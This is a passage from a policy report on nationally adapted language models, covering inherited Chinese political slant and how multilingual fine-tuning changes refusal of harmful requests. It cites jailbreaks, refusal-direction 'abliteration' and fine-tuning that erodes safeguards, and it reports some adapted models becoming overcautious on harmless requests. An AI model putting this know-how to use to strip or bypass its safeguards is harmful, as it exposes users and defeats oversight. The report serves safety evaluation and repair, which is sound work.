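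Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't prove that regulation caused the gap, but the results weaken the main alternative explanations. If Chinese-language training text fully explained the gap, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM refused least, and the version Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, although its academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate.

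Political training affects answers about other countries too. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, including Malaysia and India. On sensitive topics, about a third of Kimi K2.5's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek V3.2's stopped discussing the country in question and repeated official Chinese positions. Kimi's answer about how Australia views the international order switched after one sentence to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten topics with the most such answers, their average share across the four models was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin.

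Qwen 3.5's failure rate varied least between languages, at roughly 14% in both, which is mildly good news for adapters who start from Alibaba's models. But it failed 97.5% of the time on Taiwan, and it began an answer about Taiwanese cuisine by asserting that the island belongs to China. These rates are rough because Anthropic's model Claude scored the answers, each question ran only once per language, and the questions went through a service that may pass them to altered copies of a model. Still, the pattern is clear enough that a Malaysian adapter should test answers about Malaysia's own elections and minorities as well as about Tiananmen.

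Political content left by the original developer can also affect adapters who only want a coding assistant. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive detail, such as use in Tibet.

### American and European models

A country that starts from Llama or Mistral avoids the Chinese rules but still inherits political defaults. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* attributes regional differences between models to the choice of training data, the languages a model has to support, and moderation policies that follow local norms or law. French and American developers make these choices too, but no government in Europe or North America sets a pass mark for refusing political questions, as China does.

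Some American models also give more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, summarises six studies, published in *Nature* in 2026, which found that government control of the media influences models through their training data. Her team asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, where 50% would mean no difference (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, *Fortune*). If state media supply much of the text on a subject in some language, a model trained on that text will tend to repeat what they say, even if nobody tampers with the model.

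The same researchers further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on 6,400 news items that followed a Chinese state script. Its answers were then more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. This should concern adapters whichever source model they choose, because training a model on a national press is a similar process. 6,400 news items would be a tiny fraction of the text in a training run the size of AI Singapore's. A country whose government controls its newspapers could unintentionally add its own official positions to the model.

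Llama also refuses some political requests. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. The testers were in Australia, but the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused all five against Xi Jinping and all five against the king of Thailand. A Malaysian developer adapting Llama might want some caution about royalty because of the Sedition Act, but this caution would come from Meta's training, not from an assessment of Malaysian law.

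### What Japanese derivatives kept

Ito and Takaguchi provide the best numerical evidence on whether Chinese political content survives adaptation. They study Japan, where companies adapt Chinese models much as AI Singapore adapts Qwen. By the end of July 2025, they had found 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Some of these appear as "domestic base models" in projects organised by Japan's economy ministry.

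The researchers tested 25 models: 17 Chinese, four Japanese derivatives of Qwen, and four from Meta's Llama series. Each model received 300 questions in Chinese, for 7,500 answers in total. The questions came from a collection that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University released in August 2024 to add detail to the Basic Requirements. A hundred concerned overthrowing the state or the socialist system, another hundred harm to national security and image, and the rest separatism. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "cannot answer", and as a reservation if it contained one such as "as an AI language model".

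| Group | Models | Average share refused or answered with reservations | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% | 67.0% |
| of which Qwen | 9 | 54.2% | 29.7% | 67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% | 35.7% |
| Western (Llama) | 4 | 5.8% | 0% | 21.3% |

The fairest comparison is with the average for the original Qwen models, calculated from the paper's results for each model, because all four derivatives came from that family. By that measure, adaptation removed much of the original developer's political content. The derivatives averaged 11.7%, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 0%, one scored 11% and one scored 35.7%, which is higher than the scores of two of the original Qwen models. All four derivatives had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain the differences, and Ito and Takaguchi could not establish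 what did.

The Western average is misleading in the same way. Llama 2 13B scored 21.3%, while the other three Llama models averaged about 0.5%. Its high score reveals a problem with the questions, many of which combine Chinese politics with requests for help with deception. One asks how to use emotional manipulation to distort history and attack the Communist Party's image. Llama 2 13B declined, as might any assistant trained to avoid helping with disinformation. The derivative that scored 11% could have declined some questions for the same reason.

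Counting phrases also misses fluent answers that take Beijing's side. The 11% model answered a question about Taiwan's democratic movement by citing the Chinese constitution and calling Taiwan "an inseparable part of China". The 35.7% model called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. Neither answer, as Ito and Takaguchi print it, contains any phrase on their list. These two answers are stronger evidence of inheritance than the percentages, because a Japanese company would have no obvious reason to train a model to give them.

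Other features of the test limit what it shows about everyday use. Japanese customers would normally write in Japanese, and questions in Chinese probably bring out more of the source model's political training. The paper does not name the derivatives it tested, so outsiders can't check whether the two that scored zero were chat assistants or models that had only been pretrained, which tend to continue text and rarely refuse. However, Ito and Takaguchi read some of those two models' answers individually and found a real reduction in political content.

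### NurAI and other national models

The most direct evidence for the countries in this reference comes from the China Media Project, a non-profit research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models from ten companies, both Chinese originals and models built on them. They asked each question in a new conversation, and asked it three times if they reasonably doubted the first answer. None of the ten companies' models was completely free of what Chinese officials call "guidance of public opinion".

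That is a strict standard, since a single slanted answer is enough to fail it. The study is also qualitative, with few rates. Its examples are good evidence that slanted answers occur, but a reader cannot tell from them whether a model slants one answer in three or one in fifty. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which exists to counter foreign influence campaigns, funded the study, though the authors take responsibility for their conclusions.

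Colville and colleagues distinguish "hard propaganda", short answers full of official slogans, from "soft propaganda", ordinary-looking answers that play down criticism. The small Qwen2.5 model discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages but listed criticisms of China's reputation in only some of them, including English and Malay but not Hindi. The newer Qwen3 produced more hard propaganda. Its English answers aggressively defended Beijing's actions in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The English answers were therefore worse on this topic, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trained mainly for a Chinese audience.

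To look for the cause, the researchers wrote the first sentence of Qwen3's hidden reasoning, about what its training required it to write about China, and let the model continue. It produced a list of rules, such as avoiding negative statements. This proves little on its own, because a model will complete almost any sentence. But the result is much harder to dismiss because, CEIAS reports, the China Media Project got rules requiring neutrality when it tried the same thing with the United States, Kenya and Belgium.

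NurAI, the Malaysian assistant for Muslims, is the researchers' longest case study of a national model. Asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave balanced information. When the researchers mistakenly typed "it's" for "its", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Asking in Chinese could cause the same change. Adaptation seems to have changed how the model responds to the usual wording of a question without removing the older answer.

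NurAI's answers differed by subject and language. Some questions produced hard propaganda in English but balanced answers that cited Western news sources in Malay and Indonesian. On China's international reputation, however, the Malay and Indonesian answers contained only praise. Questions about human rights in Xinjiang produced official slogans, while questions about Tibet did not. When NurAI listed accusations about China's human rights record, it added the Chinese foreign ministry's claim that 120 countries supported China's policy. The only sources it showed were two Indonesian news outlets that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media.

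NurAI also gave religious reasons for Chinese positions. Asked in Malay whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, it warned from an Islamic perspective against labelling people hastily. It treated support for Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle, and it refused to recommend any Uyghur cultural exchange, citing security. Islamic law contains no position on Taiwan, though a Malaysian model could reasonably mention the one-China policy because Malaysia's government has one. The refusal about the Uyghurs conflicts most plainly with the values that NurAI's scholars were supposed to supply, since the Uyghurs are mostly Muslim and Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy on their behalf.

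In these tests, NurAI repeated Chinese slogans after a typing error, which it would not have done if Zetrix had borrowed only DeepSeek's design. Zetrix therefore most likely started from DeepSeek's weights, as Colville and colleagues report, or trained on a large amount of DeepSeek's output.

Some of NurAI's restrictions are local rather than Chinese in origin. On gay rights, its answers in Malay and Indonesian urged users to "turn towards Allah", while one answer in English emphasised the suffering of gay people in Malaysia and Indonesia. Colville and colleagues discuss this alongside the propaganda, as an example of how localised models can narrow the idea of human rights. Readers may agree with that criticism, but Zetrix advertises NurAI as a model that follows Islamic teaching.

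They say much less about Singapore, reporting only that the Qwen-based SEA-LION model reproduced propaganda in some languages but not others, without saying which. They tested a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. According to research they cite, compression can bring back censorship that an adapter had removed, so the full version might reproduce less propaganda. AI Singapore's engineers could settle this quickly by running the same questions on both versions.

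The UAE example is the first version of K2 Think, which MBZUAI built on Qwen2.5 and has since replaced with a version built on its own weights. It refused to discuss abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen. In English it gave the facts, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and cited the government's denials. Colville and colleagues present this as a government using Chinese technology to control information. That is possible, but the other studies suggest that it could have happened without any Emirati decision. CEIAS found that Chinese models often use official language when discussing any country's human rights, and Waight's team found that models describe governments with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. Testing the original Qwen2.5 with the same questions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

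Evidence from India suggests that the political restrictions in an adapted model do not always come from the original developer. The technology company Krutrim put its own version of DeepSeek on Indian servers in early 2025. According to the China Media Project, that version answered sensitive questions about China in detail but deflected questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, replying that it did not have "a fully formed response". *Guided Intelligence* counts this among cases of countries adapting Chinese models to censor. Krutrim evidently overcame much of the Chinese restriction, and someone then added an Indian one. That addition was a choice about national values and would have been just as easy to make with Llama.

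### Whether adapters can remove it

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor in July 2026, described an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher for a smaller model and found that the smaller model answered freely about Uyghur detention camps, while DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of them.

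For the experiment, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairing separates reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects. Four models from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of human scores. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's answers about China differed from its answers about other countries by 45 points. Each student's gap was within one point of its base model's.

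But CTGT did not remove anything. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the company's founder, writing as cgorlla, explained that the student model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and that the training material covered only finance. The American model learned about finance from a Chinese one without picking up its politics. This result is useful to a bank and weakens the case for treating every contact with a Chinese model as contamination, but it doesn't show what happens to political content already in the weights of a model being adapted.

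Research on "subliminal learning" suggests why the result might not carry over. A student model can pick up a teacher's traits, such as a liking for owls, from unrelated data, such as strings of numbers. Anthropic's research programme found that this happens only when both models share the same base model, which CTGT's teacher and student did not. Gorlla said that his company planned to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen-based student next. AI Singapore did something close to this for SEA-LION 4.5 when it trained one Qwen model on the outputs of a larger one, presumably using practice questions that went well beyond finance. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 inherited its censorship.

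Other groups have worked on Chinese weights directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes teams that changed DeepSeek-R1's political behaviour by further training or by removing the parameters most associated with censorship. The edited models reportedly answered sensitive questions and kept most of their benchmark performance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) isolated a pattern of internal activity linked to Chinese government positions in both Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and used 30 questions to test its effect on answers. Locating such patterns may eventually let developers who adapt these models reduce them without retraining the whole model.

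Removing refusals, however, does not reliably remove slanted framing. Colville and colleagues found that "abliterated" copies of DeepSeek, which developers have edited to remove the refusal behaviour, still guided readers towards official positions. They found no retrained model that had entirely stopped doing this. Refusals use much the same apology whatever the subject, so engineers can find and suppress them. Framing is harder to remove because it differs with each subject in which facts come first, which are missing and whose denial comes last. If the developer left accounts of an event out of the pretraining data, removing refusals does not supply the missing information, which can only come from new text.

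Pan and Xu's results give another reason to measure refusals and inaccuracy separately. BaiChuan refused most often, but only about 8% of its answers were completely inaccurate, in line with the American models. DeepSeek was inaccurate far more often, even though it refused far less. An adapter who chose between them by refusal rate would have picked DeepSeek, the model more likely to mislead users.

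An operator can also give the model better sources. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed Chinese government positions closely when Colville and colleagues ran it without internet access. With web search, it gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, drawing on groups such as Human Rights Watch, although Moonshot's filter cut off some other answers midway. Ansari and NurAI already use or advertise search over approved texts. A collection that included good reporting on Xinjiang might supply some of what the weights leave out, but only while the model had access to it.

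### What an adapter can test

The Japanese and Malaysian results give adapters good reason to assume that a derivative of a Chinese model has inherited some political slant, but not how much. Adapters can find out by asking the source model and the derivative the same questions. If both show a slant, the derivative probably inherited it, but if only the derivative does, someone added it during adaptation, as apparently happened in India. For these tests, adapters can reuse the paired prompts and scoring code published by CTGT and the 145 questions published by Pan and Xu.

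Those question sets need additions for Southeast Asia, India and the Gulf. Colville and colleagues found that NurAI's answer on who owns an area of land contested by China, Malaysia and Indonesia depended on the language of the question. Questions for India could cover the state of Arunachal Pradesh, which China also claims. Questions about the adapting country's own protests, minorities and press would catch the spillover that CEIAS measured. Testers should ask each question several times in Chinese and in every language the product supports, with a few ordinary typing errors. Scorers have to check for omissions and framing as well as count refusals, so in practice they need to include people who know the subject.

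A test that finds no remaining political content applies only to the copy tested. Compressing the model may bring censorship back, and a new source model can be stricter than the old one, as Qwen3 was compared with Qwen2.5. AI Singapore has changed source models several times since 2024, and each change would call for new tests.

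## What adaptation does to safeguards and how they can be restored

Adaptation can also weaken refusals that almost everyone would want to keep. Developers train models to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, for example, and later training in Malay, Hindi or Arabic can undo some of that even when every new example is harmless. Some models instead refuse more after adaptation, including requests they should answer.

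### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

At each layer of the network, a language model converts its input into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Researchers can collect these lists for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract:

v = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The result, v, is a direction inside the model that separates the two kinds of request. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Andy Arditi and others that traced refusal to a single direction of this kind, and later work that found several. Either way, whether a model with billions of parameters refuses depends largely on a small part of what it computes.

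Ordinary training on example answers does nothing to protect that part, because the loss counts only the questions in the training set. Suppose those questions are about recipes and history, and a change to the weights would slightly improve the recipes but also make the model more willing to discuss explosives. Training would make that change because it lowers the loss. The examples also nearly always start by answering the question. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites research which found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, where a refusal normally appears.

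In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published an early demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model comply with more harmful requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a similar result for training on new languages, including invented ones. However, in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues found only a modest effect from ordinary harmless examples, and argue that the risk depends on whether training moves a model from refusing to answering. Other research that Hawkins and colleagues cite suggests that training shifts the structures behind refusal without erasing them, which would explain why some repairs work without retraining the model.

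### Harmless training in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues ran the largest study of this effect across languages. They started with six small chat models, two each from Meta's Llama 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They used Gemini to generate 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and had Gemini translate the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each of the nine languages, with three random seeds and either one or three passes through the data. That gave 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 adapted models. The six originals and 27 runs at other settings brought the total to 357.

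Each model then received 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, both in English and in the language of its training. Native speakers had corrected the translated requests. The researchers translated the replies back into English, and another model judged whether each reply complied. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so a higher rate is worse. To compare a model before and after training, they divide one rate by the other:

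R = (compliance rate after training) / (compliance rate before training)

An R above 1 means that the model answers more harmful requests after training than before. The Gemma model with 1 billion parameters complied with 17.7% of the 440 requests in Portuguese before training and 60.3% after one pass through the Portuguese examples, so R is 60.3 / 17.7, or 3.4.

| Source model | Training language | Test language | Before | After | R |
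|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Portuguese | English | 30.2% | 72.0% | 2.4 |
| | | Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Hindi | English | 34.5% | 50.5% | 1.5 |
| | | Hindi | 23.0% | 13.7% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Hindi | English | 83.2% | 36.5% | 0.4 |
| | | Hindi | 42.3% | 4.8% | 0.1 |

All three models learned from translations of the same 1,000 examples, but their safety changed in different directions. The smallest Qwen model refused more harmful requests after training in every language except Chinese. It also answered fewer harmless ones, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training had damaged it. Some models trained for five passes complied with no harmful requests because they had stopped working properly. A drop in compliance with harmful requests is therefore reassuring only if the model still answers ordinary questions.

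The larger models changed less overall. The Gemma model with 4 billion parameters barely changed after training in English. After training in another language, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, but its compliance in the training language rose sharply. The version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did. The larger Llama model became more compliant in English whichever language it was trained in, but its compliance in the training language rose for only four of the nine languages.

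General ability did not reliably predict these changes. The researchers gave every model a short version of MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge. For the smallest Gemma, higher scores went with higher compliance. For the smallest Llama, compliance rose while ability fell, and for several others compliance fell while ability held steady or improved. A builder who checks only that an adapted model still performs well learns very little about whether it still refuses.

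### What tests in English miss

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma would have passed a safety test in English, where its refusals looked intact or even stronger, but in Portuguese it answered harmful requests that the original model would have refused. For the smallest Llama, an English test would have been wrong in the opposite direction. After training in Hindi, the model complied with harmful requests more often in English and less often in Hindi, so an English test would have suggested that the risk to Hindi users had risen when the measured rate of compliance in Hindi had fallen.

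Hawkins and colleagues also report that in two-thirds of cases, testing in the training language gave a larger relative increase than the standard English comparison. This comparison can mislead because a ratio makes changes from a low starting point look bigger, and compliance usually started lower in the other languages than in English. In the first two rows of the table, R is 2.4 in English and 3.4 in Portuguese, but the increases are almost the same, at 42 and 43 percentage points. The cases where compliance rose in one language and fell in the other are better evidence against English-only testing, because they appear whether the change is measured as a ratio or in percentage points.

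The lower starting rates are puzzling. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which harmful requests in low-resource languages, those with little text online, got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in high-resource languages. That suggests the small models should also have been more compliant in Hindi than in English. Perhaps they wrote Hindi so badly that many replies did not count as help, in which case better Hindi alone would raise a model's compliance rate. But the researchers measured how well each model predicted ordinary text in its training language and found a consistent change only for Irish, so better language skills are unlikely to explain all of the increase in compliance.

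Their measurements inside the models gave no simple explanation either. They calculated the direction v for each model before and after training and measured how far it had moved. In five of the six models, English training moved it furthest but often changed compliance least. In the two Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance, while in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models they came with more refusals. These patterns rest on only nine training languages per model, but they suggest that anyone adapting a model cannot judge the damage from the amount of change in the weights and has to test the model's answers.

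These findings come from small models and light training. The main experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters, while the SEA-LION versions that AI Singapore built on Qwen have 27 or 32 billion. A smaller check with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 14 billion parameters gave similar results, with Llama more compliant in English after training and Qwen less so, but it covered only English and Hindi. The training used a thousand examples, compared with the roughly 8 million pairs that AI Singapore used for its fourth-generation Qwen model. Heavier training might do more damage, or the extra data might include enough refusals to prevent it. Hawkins and colleagues tested no national model and no training in Malay, Tamil or Arabic. Their Tagalog results, the only ones from Southeast Asia, are among the least certain, because only 74% of a sample of replies were accurately translated back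 into English, compared with 99% for Hindi.

One of AI Singapore's fourth-generation models, with 27 billion parameters, is also built on Gemma 3. The Portuguese result is a good reason to test that model in Malay and Tamil, but it is not enough to predict the outcome.

### SEA-LION

Official descriptions of SEA-LION's safety conflict. IMDA, the Singapore regulator that helps run the programme, lists "Safety-tuned for SEA context and aligned with human-curated data" among the models' core capabilities. But in the model card for the Qwen-based version 4.5, last updated in May 2026, AI Singapore says the model "has not been aligned for safety". It tells developers and users to do their own safety training, and says nobody tested the model against adversarial prompts, which are designed to get round its refusals.

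IMDA's page dates from January 2026, four months before that card, and describes the whole SEA-LION family, so it may refer to other versions. It is still misleading for a government agency or company that reads the page and then downloads version 4.5. The card is more reliable because the people who trained that model wrote it specifically about it.

The card's phrase "not aligned for safety" means that AI Singapore added no safety training of its own to version 4.5 and gives no assurance about any safeguards left from Qwen. The model probably kept many of the refusals that Alibaba had trained into Qwen, because AI Singapore made it by distillation from a larger Qwen model and merging. A buyer would want to know how often Qwen3.6-27B and the SEA-LION model made from it comply with the same requests in the same languages, but the card instead reports tests of language, conversation and instruction-following.

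The safety category in SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's main test, measures whether models recognize unsafe content, not whether they refuse harmful requests. When Susanto and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, the category consisted of detecting toxic text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. By September 2026, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8*, it also included judging whether requests and replies were culturally inappropriate. A model can correctly label a request as harmful and still comply when a user makes it.

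*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) covers the newer task, using requests about local customs, taboos and public figures that native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries wrote and checked. The fourth-generation, Gemma-based SEA-LION averaged 84.2 out of 100 for recognising harm in requests, compared with 83.8 for the Gemma model it came from, so adaptation left this ability almost unchanged. Several of the researchers work at AI Singapore, so this is not an independent test. Even a large gain would have shown little about dangerous requests, because knowing that a joke about a Thai ritual would offend people is different from refusing to help with a weapon.

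### K2 Think

The UAE's developers have published far more. They released safety scores for both versions of K2 Think, the first built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the second on MBZUAI's own K2-V2. For the first version, *K2-Think* (2025) gives the average share of safe responses in four areas, with 100 test cases from each of 23 datasets. MBZUAI's results for version 2 cover four other areas.

| First version, September 2025 | Safe | Version 2, January 2026 | Safe |
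|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing high-risk requests | 83% | Content and public safety | 98.2% |
| Staying safe through a long conversation | 89% | Truthfulness and reliability | 98.0% |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 56% | Societal alignment | 97.3% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | 72% | Data and infrastructure | 83.0% |

The averages of 75% and 94% come from different tests, although the developers call both sets of areas "Safety-4". Version 2's areas include bias and misinformation, which the first version's did not cover separately. The results on narrower topics are more informative. The first version gave a safe response to only 47% of requests for help with cyberattacks and 49% of those involving physical danger. MBZUAI reports that version 2 refuses 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits security flaws, a large improvement on earlier releases. But MBZUAI still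 rates the risk for data and infrastructure as "Critical" in the model card, because the model handles sensitive personal information poorly.

*K2-Think* reports no scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the same tests, so the weak results on cyberattacks could have come from that model or from the Emirati training on mathematics and code. This uncertainty matters less for the second version, which was not built on a foreign model.

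SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* reports that the security company Adversa AI bypassed the first version's safeguards in 2025, soon after its release. Independent checks of the second version have focused on other qualities. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that it makes up answers less often than K2-V2, with a hallucination rate of 52% instead of 89%. That result matters for reliability but is little evidence of how the model handles refusals.

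Malaysian users know less about their models, and the independent tests of ILMU and NurAI that Chan Tzu Kit called for would help them learn more.

### Adding safety examples to the training data

The most direct repair is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples, so that forgetting how to refuse raises the loss. MBZUAI did this for K2-V2. According to the paper *K2-V2*, the team took harmful questions from four public datasets and added disguised and reworded versions. The finished model gave the desired response in 12,702 of 14,700 test cases, or 86.4%. The tests include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer program, and refusing them lowers the score. This excessive caution was one of the model's main weaknesses, though MBZUAI says K2 Think V2 has since overcome it.

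Most answers in K2-V2's core set of examples came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. If the safety examples were made the same way, the UAE's "100% sovereign" model learned its refusals largely from an American one. That hardly matters for requests about explosives, but the American model's refusals on religion, sex or the government may not match Emirati law or opinion.

Researchers have tried the same approach on SEA-LION. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) used 25,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe, to adapt the model to Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the best combination of methods cut toxic output by 99%. Because a model could achieve that by refusing everything, the researchers also counted how often it refused safe requests and tested its general ability. Toxic language is a narrower problem than dangerous instructions, so the 99% is not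 a general measure of safety. But the experiment shows that an adapter can add substantial protection to a national model with a modest amount of data.

The quality of the refusals matters as much as their number. In another study covered by the review, researchers trained multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. When the data was unfiltered, attempts to bypass the safeguards succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often than before the training. The increase came from o1-mini's ambiguous, partial refusals, and filtering them out reduced it. A team that trained a Hindi model got results as good with 40,000 filtered preference examples as with 200,000 unfiltered ones. AI Singapore, which has native speakers on its staff and already generates millions of examples, could probably make this repair more easily than any other.

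Refusals that an adapter adds are no harder to train out than the original developer's. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further and may weaken the refusals by accident, as happened with the 1,000 harmless examples.

### Smaller changes to the weights

An adapter can also limit how far training moves the model. Hawkins and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W fixed and learns two much smaller matrices, A and B:

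W′ = W + (α / r) BA

Here r is the inner dimension shared by A and B, and α/r determines how strongly the addition is weighted. The main experiments set α/r to 8. When the researchers repeated some of them at 2, compliance with harmful requests in English rose much less. After training in Hindi, the smallest Gemma complied with 45% of these requests at 2 and 77% at 8, compared with 30% before the training.

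Gentler training helped much less in the language the model had been trained on. The same Gemma complied with 43% of the Hindi requests at the gentler setting and 42% at the stronger one, up from 17% originally. The smallest Llama, trained in Portuguese, complied with 26% of Portuguese requests at both settings. Only the Gemma trained in Portuguese clearly improved in its training language. Its compliance rate was 60% at the stronger setting and 43% at the gentler one, which was still more than twice the original rate. An adapter who tested only in English would have overestimated the benefit of gentler training.

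Han and Takahashi list more selective methods, such as SafeLoRA and Lisa, that aim to protect safety during training by limiting how the model's weights can change. These limits also restrict what the model can learn, including a new language such as Tamil. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of new text needs to change more than one trained on 1,000 examples, so these methods suit a company's fine-tuning of SEA-LION better than AI Singapore's continued pretraining. They also don't protect against later changes, because whoever trains the model next can ignore the limits.

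### Merging back towards the source model

AI Singapore already merges its adapted models with assistants from the original developers, mainly to recover abilities lost in training. If the source model has a 30% share in a simple average, the merge undoes 30% of every change that adaptation made to the weights. This may partly restore any refusals that adaptation weakened, but it also undoes 30% of the changes that taught the model Burmese. These percentages are only a guide, since behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. AI Singapore reported that merging its third-generation Llama version improved language scores, but finding out what it did to refusals would require measuring them before and after.

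A simple merge with a Qwen or DeepSeek assistant would also bring back some of its political refusals. Some methods try to restore only the safety behaviour. RESTA, which Han and Takahashi include in their comparison, uses a copy of the source assistant that has been deliberately made unsafe. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives an estimate of what safety training contributed, and the team adapting the model adds a fraction of that difference to its own version. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a related method that finds the layers most involved in safety in a well-protected model and transplants them into a model specialised in a low-resource language. It needs no training, and the developers report safer answers with no loss on general tests. Another technique edits a small set of weights that seem to control safety behaviour. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models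 in eight languages, it lowered the success rate of attacks with almost no effect on reasoning. These results look promising for countries with little safety data in their own languages, but they come from the methods' own developers.

### Corrections after training

Many organisations download a model that someone else has adapted, often without knowing how it was changed. Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese government research institute, studied how such adaptation affects safety and whether a ready-made patch can restore it. They selected public derivatives of two small models and compared each with the original assistant on 15 benchmarks. The table shows the average change in percentage points, and a minus sign always means the derivative was worse.

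| | Eight derivatives of Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Four derivatives of Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Safe responses to requests about cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The two families differ in roughly the same way as in the multilingual study. The Llama derivatives became less safe, while the Qwen derivatives became far too cautious. The Llama figure for harmful requests overstates the effect of adaptation, because one of the eight models is the pretrained Llama, which never went through the assistant's safety training. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points. Adaptation to another language does not always reduce safety. Vikhr, a Russian-language derivative, was 6 points safer than the original Llama assistant. Safety notes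 on the model cards did not reliably predict the results.

The patch reuses the direction v, which Han and Takahashi calculate once from the original assistant and turn into a small set of weight changes that strengthen refusal. Any derivative of the same assistant can load these changes without further training. The calculation takes a minute or two on an older chip. On the Llama derivatives, the patch raised safety on harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than adaptation had lowered it, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. Averaged over all four measures, the patch recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost.

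The patch recovered only about a third of the overall loss on the Qwen derivatives, and the versions that improved safety most tended to reduce usefulness more. This is unsurprising, since those models' main fault was excessive refusal and the patch was designed to strengthen refusal. Whoever adapts a model needs to know which way it has drifted before choosing a correction.

Han and Takahashi calculated the patch from some benchmark questions and tested it on others from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of request. The benchmarks are almost entirely in English, and the patch may do less in Malay or Hindi, as gentler training did. They do not claim that it withstands attackers who adapt to it or who have the weights. A chatbot's operator can keep the patch in place, but someone with a copy of the model can leave it out. They acknowledge that publishing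 the patch also carries a risk, because knowing where refusal sits inside a model can help people who want to remove it.

A competing method, SafetyLock, adjusts the values a model computes as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Its developers reported that it cut harmful responses from about 60% to under 1% in models they had trained on toxic data. That is a much larger effect, but the models were much worse to begin with, and the protection exists only on servers whose operators use SafetyLock.

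### Guard models for regional languages

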